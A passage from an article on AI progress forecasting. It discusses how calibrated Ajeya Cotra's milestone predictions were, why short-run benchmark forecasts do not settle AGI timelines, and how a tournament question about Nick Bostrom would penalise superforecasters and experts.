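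If AI manages all five easier tasks and the math paper by the end of the year, it will have achieved six of the ten milestones, where her probabilities implied five. Her forecasts would then be well calibrated, even though she thinks AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected.

### Why benchmark forecasts don't settle the date

Even so, Cotra doesn't think the early milestones should automatically raise her estimates for the much larger changes she also forecast. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Most forecasting questions also concern tasks of this kind.

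Another reason for caution is that the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. That comparison was about risk rather than the date of AGI, but both require a judgment that short-run questions don't test.

A forecaster who uses benchmark scores to predict when AI will be able to do a whole job has to decide what score would show that it can. Two people could correctly predict every time horizon until 2028 and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace a remote worker. Patel's forecasts about doing taxes and learning on the job come closer to testing whether AI can do a whole job, but they run to 2028 and 2032.

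One of the tournament's unresolved questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters will receive a penalty of 0.98 and experts 0.83. If he doesn't, the penalties will be 0.0001 and 0.008, so the question will hardly separate the two groups.
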